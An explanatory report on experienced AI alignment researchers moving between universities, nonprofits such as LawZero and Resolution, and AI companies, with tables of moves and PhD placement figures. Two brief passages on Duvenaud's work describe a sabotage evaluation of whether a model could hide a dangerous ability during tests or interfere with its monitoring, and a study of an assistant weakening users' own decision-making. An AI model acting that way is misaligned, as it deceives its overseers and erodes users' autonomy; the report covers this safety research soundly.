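Universities could gain advisers quickly if experienced alignment researchers at nonprofits and companies took faculty posts. Most known moves since 2019 have been out of universities, although few of the professors involved resigned. The clearest return is David Duvenaud's move from Anthropic back to the University of Toronto. It is unclear how many people have moved from nonprofits to universities.

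### Who moved, and who kept a university post

Professors who resign usually stop supervising students, but those on leave can come back, and those with joint posts may keep taking students. The table therefore shows what happened to each person's university post as well as the direction of the move. "By" marks the latest possible date.

| Direction | Person | Date | Move | University post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
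| Faculty to nonprofit | Daniel Murfet | Early 2025 | Melbourne to Timaeus, then Resolution | Given up |
| Faculty to nonprofit | Yoshua Bengio | June 2025 | Montreal to LawZero | Kept, joint |
| Faculty to nonprofit | David Krueger | 2025 | Montreal to Evitable | Kept, on leave for 2026 |
| Faculty to nonprofit | Jacob Steinhardt | By 2026 | Berkeley to Transluce | Kept, joint |
| Faculty to company | Sam Bowman | Summer 2022 | NYU to Anthropic | Kept, on leave |
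| Faculty to company | David Duvenaud | June 2023 | Toronto to Anthropic | Kept, on leave |
| Faculty to company | Boaz Barak | By December 2024 | Harvard to OpenAI | Kept, joint since fall 2025 |
| Faculty to company | Roger Grosse | By 2026 | Toronto to Anthropic | Kept, joint |
| Faculty to company | Samuel Albanie | By 2026 | Cambridge to Google DeepMind | Given up |
| Company to faculty | Jacob Steinhardt | By September 2020 | OpenAI to Berkeley | New |
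| Company to faculty | David Duvenaud | October 2024 | Anthropic to Toronto | Back from leave |

The table leaves out board seats and advisory work, such as Kolter's roles at OpenAI and Gray Swan. It also leaves out Casper, who went straight from a doctorate to a professorship.

In seven of the nine outward moves, the professor kept the university post, so department web pages changed much less than the amount of supervision available. Steinhardt's arrival at Berkeley is the closest case here to a move from a nonprofit to a faculty post, since Steinhardt had also worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

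These cases come from professors' own pages, staff pages and the announcements of new organisations, so they are a biased sample. A famous professor who founds a nonprofit gets into the news, while a research engineer who leaves a nonprofit to start a PhD appears, at most, on a department's list of students. Even if equal numbers of people were moving each way, a list like this would show mostly departures from universities. A fairer test would be to find out where everyone who worked at a few safety nonprofits in 2020 is now.

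### LawZero

Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, on June 3, 2025. It grew out of a new line of research he took up in 2023, after seeing how fast private labs were moving towards AI with general human abilities. According to LawZero (2025), the organisation already had more than 15 researchers and chose to be a nonprofit to protect its work from commercial and government pressure.

The researchers are building Scientist AI. AI companies increasingly train agents, which pursue goals by taking actions. Scientist AI would instead learn to understand the world and answer questions about it truthfully, with no goals of its own. It would first be used to check other systems. For example, if an agent proposed deleting a company's files, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the deletion if it was too high. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products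 in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*.

The magazine puts LawZero's initial funding at $40 million, but Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025) gives $30 million. Both could be right if the magazine, which is Canadian, meant Canadian dollars, since US$30 million was worth about C$41 million at the time. The early donors included Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Future of Life Institute, which also fund alignment research at universities.

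Bengio has kept his post at the University of Montreal. Fortune (2026) called him a professor there in January, and his homepage lists him as a full professor and as LawZero's co-president and scientific director. He can therefore still be an adviser of record. LawZero is also tied to the university system through Mila, where it began and which is now its operating partner. A doctoral student at Montreal could in principle have Bengio as supervisor and work with LawZero's researchers every day.

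The earlier count of nine alignment-focused advisers did not include Bengio. If he still takes new students, counting him at half time, like Steinhardt, would add less than one place a year.

He told Fortune that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because his research pointed to a technical solution. Krueger, at the same university, thinks the main obstacles are political. Both nevertheless decided that a new nonprofit was a better use of their time than a full-time professorship.

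### Resolution, and a mathematician who gave up tenure

In June 2026, seven people from the research nonprofit Timaeus and the UK government's AI Security Institute launched Sequent Research. Two weeks later they renamed it Resolution because a startup had taken the original name a month before they did, according to *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*. They hope to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

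The founders want better reasons to believe that an AI system that behaves well in training will also behave well where nobody can test it. One approach is to learn more about how neural networks learn. Another is to prove that a training method makes unsafe behaviour unlikely, given enough time and data. They don't expect to prove this for real neural networks, but they hope to prove it under simplifying assumptions, then use experiments to bring actual training closer to those assumptions. They also plan to have AI systems do much of the research.

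The launch announcement describes only one of the seven, Daniel Murfet, as having given up a faculty post. According to MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, he was a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who worked on algebraic geometry and logic, and he left in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus. That was more than a year before Resolution existed, so he did not leave the university to join Resolution.

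Among the other founders, Geoffrey Irving had been chief scientist at the AI Security Institute and had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Alex Holness-Tofts had led strategy and operations for the institute's grant programme, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*. Jacob Pfau, one of He He's alignment students, was still on NYU's list of doctoral students in October, and so was helping to run the new organisation before finishing the degree.

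Murfet was never on the list of alignment advisers, which covers only North America and Britain, but the loss still matters. Murfet's alignment research applies singular learning theory, which uses algebraic geometry to study how models learn. Few advisers can judge the work of students with theoretical interests, and a tenured mathematician who knew the subject could have supervised such students for decades.

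Resolution is unlikely to replace that supervision, because its founders plan to hire experienced researchers and have no current plans to recruit people who still need a lot of mentoring. Resolution acknowledges that this could reduce opportunities for newcomers and may worsen a shortage of people experienced enough to found new organisations. It also says that healthy scientific fields usually have close contact between generations, and asks for ideas on creating something like postdocs for younger researchers.

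The new organisation has far more money than any university alignment group. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million in basic funding and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The total is about nine times what CHAI received in its two main grants, which were meant to last ten years. At $300,000 each, the $108 million would pay for 360 American doctorates, or more than 20 years of new students at the estimated 16 a year. Universities would need more advisers to spend the money faster than that. A small part of the Coefficient Giving grant is for grants to other researchers, some of whom may be professors.

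The AI Security Institute has funded outside researchers on a larger scale. The institute says its Alignment Project had £27 million available, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and has announced its first 60 grantees. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. If even one in ten of those institutions has a professor who would supervise an alignment thesis, the broad count of 31 safety-adjacent advisers is much too low as a worldwide figure.

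### Duvenaud's return from Anthropic

Duvenaud writes in *David Kristjanson Duvenaud* that he was at Anthropic from June 2023 to October 2024. He led a team of five that designed tests for the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public commitments on how it will handle more capable models.

In one paper from this period, Duvenaud and colleagues tested whether a model could secretly undermine the people overseeing it, for example by hiding a dangerous ability during a test or interfering with the monitoring of its behaviour. They ran the tests on Anthropic's Claude and concluded that minimal precautions were enough at the time, but that stronger ones would probably be necessary soon. Grosse and Bowman were co-authors, so three professors on the faculty of Toronto or NYU contributed to Anthropic's safety research.

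Duvenaud kept his post at the University of Toronto while he worked at Anthropic, and he has since returned to advising there. An undated university page lists him as an associate professor on leave, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute gave him a five-year chair that began three months before he finished at Anthropic. He now describes the period as an extended sabbatical and links to instructions for joining his group.

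Before joining Anthropic, he mostly studied probabilistic models. Now that he is back, he works mainly on AI governance and civilizational alignment, which he wrote about with Krueger and others in 2025. Students who want to study those subjects have gained a well-informed adviser, although the narrow count of technical alignment advisers hasn't grown.

He also seems to have stayed connected to Anthropic's research after leaving the job. In 2026 he and three co-authors published a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which required access to the company's data and used methods that protect users' privacy. They looked for cases where the assistant weakened people's ability to think or decide for themselves, such as by writing messages to a partner that the user then sent word for word. Severe risks appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, but were much more common in conversations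 about relationships and lifestyle.

Duvenaud is also on LawZero's website, which lists him as a Toronto professor. A professor can evidently have connections with a company and a nonprofit without resigning from the university, though each connection takes time that could go to students.

### Where new AI PhDs go

Across AI as a whole, the share of new North American PhDs who took academic jobs fell from 42.1% in 2010 to 23.7% in 2019, while industry's share rose from 44.4% to 65.7% (AI Index, 2021). The latest AI-only figures are for 2024, when 31.6% went into academia. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives industry's share that year as both 62.75% and 65%. The lower figure includes people who were self-employed, unemployed or in another category in the total, and the higher one excludes them.

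The numbers of people behind these shares are more informative:

| Year | New AI PhDs entering academia | New AI PhDs entering industry |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 72 | 76 |
| 2019 | 65 | 180 |
| 2022 | 79 | 280 |
| 2024 | 145 | 288 |

Academia's share of graduates fell in the 2010s mostly because companies hired many more of them, and the number entering academia hardly changed. Between 2022 and 2024 the number entering academia almost doubled, while the number entering industry rose by only eight. Stanford HAI attributes all the growth in those two years to academia, but 66 of the 80 additional graduates in its figures went there.

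That increase may not have lasted. For all computing PhDs awarded in the United States, academia's share fell from 40.1% in 2024 to 33.1% in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association. The 2025 figures for AI PhDs alone aren't available yet.

Six of the 13 CHAI graduates with known destinations (46%) took a university job first, compared with about 28% of new AI PhDs from 2020 to 2024. But four of the six became postdocs, and one of those later went to Meta. At CHAI's rate of two professors per 13 graduates, two or three of the estimated 16 new alignment students each year would eventually become professors. The table of moves lists nine professors who took outside jobs over about five years, so the new professors could more than make up for the time lost to those jobs if they all stayed in alignment and kept working full-time at their universities.

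Stanford HAI thinks its figures challenge the idea of a brain drain from universities. The figures are reassuring about new graduates, but they don't measure whether established professors are leaving. The AI Index counted 42 AI professors who left North American universities for industry in 2018 and 33 in 2019. Of the 2019 group, 28 had tenure. Carnegie Mellon lost 16 between 2004 and 2019, the most of any university.

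More recent data on professors in all areas of computing suggest that few of those who leave go to companies. In CRA's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, 7.5% of the losses that departments reported in 2025 were to industry, 39% to retirement and 38% to other academic jobs. These figures probably miss professors on leave, like Bowman, and those with joint posts, like Barak, because they have not left their university posts. Leave and joint posts account for seven of the nine outward moves in alignment.

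Computing departments also hired 55 people from industry in 2025, 13% of new hires whose previous position was known. Fifteen became teaching professors, and CRA reports that most of the rest also took jobs off the tenure track. But its figures for assistant professors suggest otherwise. About 25 of the 218 new assistant professors did not come from a postdoc, another university or a recent PhD, so as many as 25 may have come from industry. The survey has no separate category for people from nonprofits.

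### Why people leave, and what might bring them back

Companies pay more than universities, and the richest nonprofits now do too. Resolution pays well above academic norms, though it won't match the equity that leading AI companies offer. It also wants to buy enough computing power for AI systems to do research on a large scale, while a professor usually has to find a grant for each additional student's experiments.

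Access to models may matter even more. Companies sometimes keep their strongest models private for long periods and may refuse to share them with outside groups that lack good security. Resolution expects to spread the cost of security over many projects. A professor with eight students would have trouble doing that and would usually have to work with a company, as Duvenaud has.

People who expect very capable AI within a few years also worry that researchers will learn from each other too slowly. Resolution's founders argue that separate organisations that share ideas only every six months would have very few chances to do so before superintelligence arrives. But if it arrives later than they expect, a field that hired all its experienced people and trained few new ones could run short of researchers in the 2030s.

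Universities offer more independence. A tenured professor can criticise a company in public and spend years on an unfashionable idea. Resolution's founders decided not to join an AI company partly because, as they put it, "We might need to yell". They also thought safety research inside companies had narrowed to too few approaches. Resolution plans to publish openly by default, but will first check whether its results could be misused.

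Tenure protects that freedom, but it also makes leaving less risky. Bowman could go to Anthropic in 2022 knowing he had a permanent post at NYU. This is good for the professor, and sometimes for the university if the professor returns knowing more. But a department may be unable to hire a replacement while someone on leave still holds the post. A four-year absence covers most of a doctorate, so applicants would benefit from a limit on leave or money for a temporary replacement who could advise students.

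Universities might hire more people from nonprofits if more applied, since they have vacancies. Departments filled 78% of the assistant professorships they tried to fill in 2025, but only 57% of the associate professorships, which would suit many experienced researchers. At every level, the most common reason a post went unfilled was that candidates turned down offers. Competition for posts is harder at the universities where most alignment students want to go. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) found that the supply of PhDs largely keeps pace with demand for research faculty at leading universities, and that unmet demand is mainly at universities that focus on teaching.

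A nonprofit researcher who wants a faculty job also needs an academic record. Of the 218 new assistant professors, 38% came from postdocs and 34% from other universities. A researcher whose best work appeared in blog posts will struggle to compete with them, and one without a doctorate would have to spend five or six years getting one before applying.

Universities could make more use of nonprofit researchers by appointing them part-time. Only universities can award doctorates, but a researcher at Resolution or Redwood with such an appointment could co-advise a student with a professor in robustness or security, who would provide the formal supervision. Harvard's co-adviser rule for Casper's computer science students is a similar arrangement within one university. But the researcher would have to want students, and the nonprofit would have to give up some of the researcher's time.
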